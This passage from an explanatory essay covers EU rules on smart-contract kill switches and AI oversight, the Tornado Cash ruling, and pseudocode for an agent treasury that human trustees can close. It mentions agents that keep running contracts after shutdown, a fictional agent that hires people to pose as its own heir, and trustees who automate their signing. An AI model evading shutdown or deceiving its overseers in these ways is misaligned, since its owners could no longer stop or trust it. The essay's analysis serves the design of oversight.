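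Article 36 would therefore not normally cover a treasury that pays suppliers, but it might cover a contract that a vendor supplied so that different companies' agents could sell one another sensor data. According to the German regulator's summary, Bundesnetzagentur's *smart contract*, the rule aims to help smart contracts work together across different fields, so it was probably not written with runaway agents in mind. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, adds that stopping the contract implies the consent of both parties. That suits an ordinary agreement, but in an emergency the party gaining from a fault could refuse.

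Article 36 remained in force in early December 2026, but the EU may delete it. The blockchain industry had objected to its "kill switch", according to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argued that key terms such as "robustness" were not clearly defined, that no agreed technical standards existed, and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with unchangeable ledgers.

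The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the deletion and the Commission's reasons for it. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), also from June, opposed the deletion. The opinion conceded that the rules were unclear but warned that removing them would leave automated data sharing without minimum safeguards. The journalist Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October and that talks can begin once Parliament has agreed its own. On 19 November, a campaign coalition's appeal, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), still treated the package as a proposal.

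The Commission's complaint about vague terms is reasonable, but its point about unchangeable ledgers is weaker. A ledger can keep every past transaction while a contract on it stops accepting new ones. Balancer's pools, for example, had a pause function even though nobody could rewrite their code. The requirement does rule out contracts that nobody can stop, as intended.

The EU's AI Act deals with the agents instead. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Ending the process may not put an agent with a treasury in a safe state, because payments it has already approved can still go out.

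High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not paying a company's suppliers. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

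An American ruling shows how hard it is to apply existing law to a contract that nobody controls. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

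The ruling concerned only one sanctions law and only the contracts that nobody could alter. The court didn't say that the ether inside such contracts belonged to nobody, or that people who deploy harmful contracts are immune from prosecution. Still, the ruling gives designers an awkward incentive to destroy any stop key, because a court can give orders to whoever keeps one, as Arbitrum's token holders found.

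Some AI companies are writing rules that require their models to stop when told. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published for its models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. But a model could follow the code perfectly, accept shutdown, and still leave a contract running. A more useful rule for agents that use blockchains would forbid them to deploy any contract that their owner couldn't stop.

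### A stop that nobody can remove

A fixed contract can include a stop for humans, and fixing the code then protects the stop as well, because the agents can't vote it away. AgentCity's human panel could freeze agents but also change the rules. The trustees in the following version of the treasury can only keep it open or close it:

```
function renew()
    require caller is trustees           // 2 of 3 keys
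    require closed is false
    activeUntil = today + 30 days

function close()
    require caller is trustees, or today > activeUntil + 90 days
    closed = true

function refund()
    require closed is true
    pay whole balance to refundAddress   // fixed at the start

function execute(proposal)
    require closed is false
    require today <= activeUntil
    ...                                  // the existing checks
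```

No function reopens the treasury, so a thief who has copied the trustees' keys can't undo a closure. The thief could close the treasury to disrupt the owners' business, or threaten to, but the money would go back to the owners. The refund address must have different keys from the trustees', or the thief could close the treasury and collect the balance.

The monthly renewal deals with lost keys. With an ordinary stop button, losing two of the three keys would leave nobody able to stop the agents. With monthly renewal, payments end within 30 days of the last renewal, and 90 days later anyone can close the treasury and trigger the refund. Suppliers go unpaid in the meantime, so this design gives up some reliability to ensure that the agents can't keep operating without supervisors.

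`close` and `refund` are separate because a failed payment undoes everything else in the same call. If one function did both jobs and the refund address couldn't accept the money, nobody could ever close the treasury. The stop also mustn't depend, as the Parity wallets did, on another contract that someone could destroy.

A formal proof, like the one for Ethereum's deposit contract, could show that the treasury can pay only the refund address once `closed` is true, but not that anyone would notice a problem in time. Because agents act fast, the contract still needs a compulsory wait or the weekly cap. With the cap at 10 ether, trustees who took three days to react would lose at most 10 of the 500 ether, unless someone had also misused the human key for larger payments.

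The contract also cannot check that a human holds the trustees' keys. Hu and Fangting explore this problem in a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a human heir. In their story, attackers forge proof of an owner's death, the designers add more and more checks, and an agent hires people to help it pose as its own heir. A trustee tired of signing every month could defeat the treasury's safeguard with much less effort, by writing a short program to sign. The treasury would then stay open whether or not a person was paying attention.
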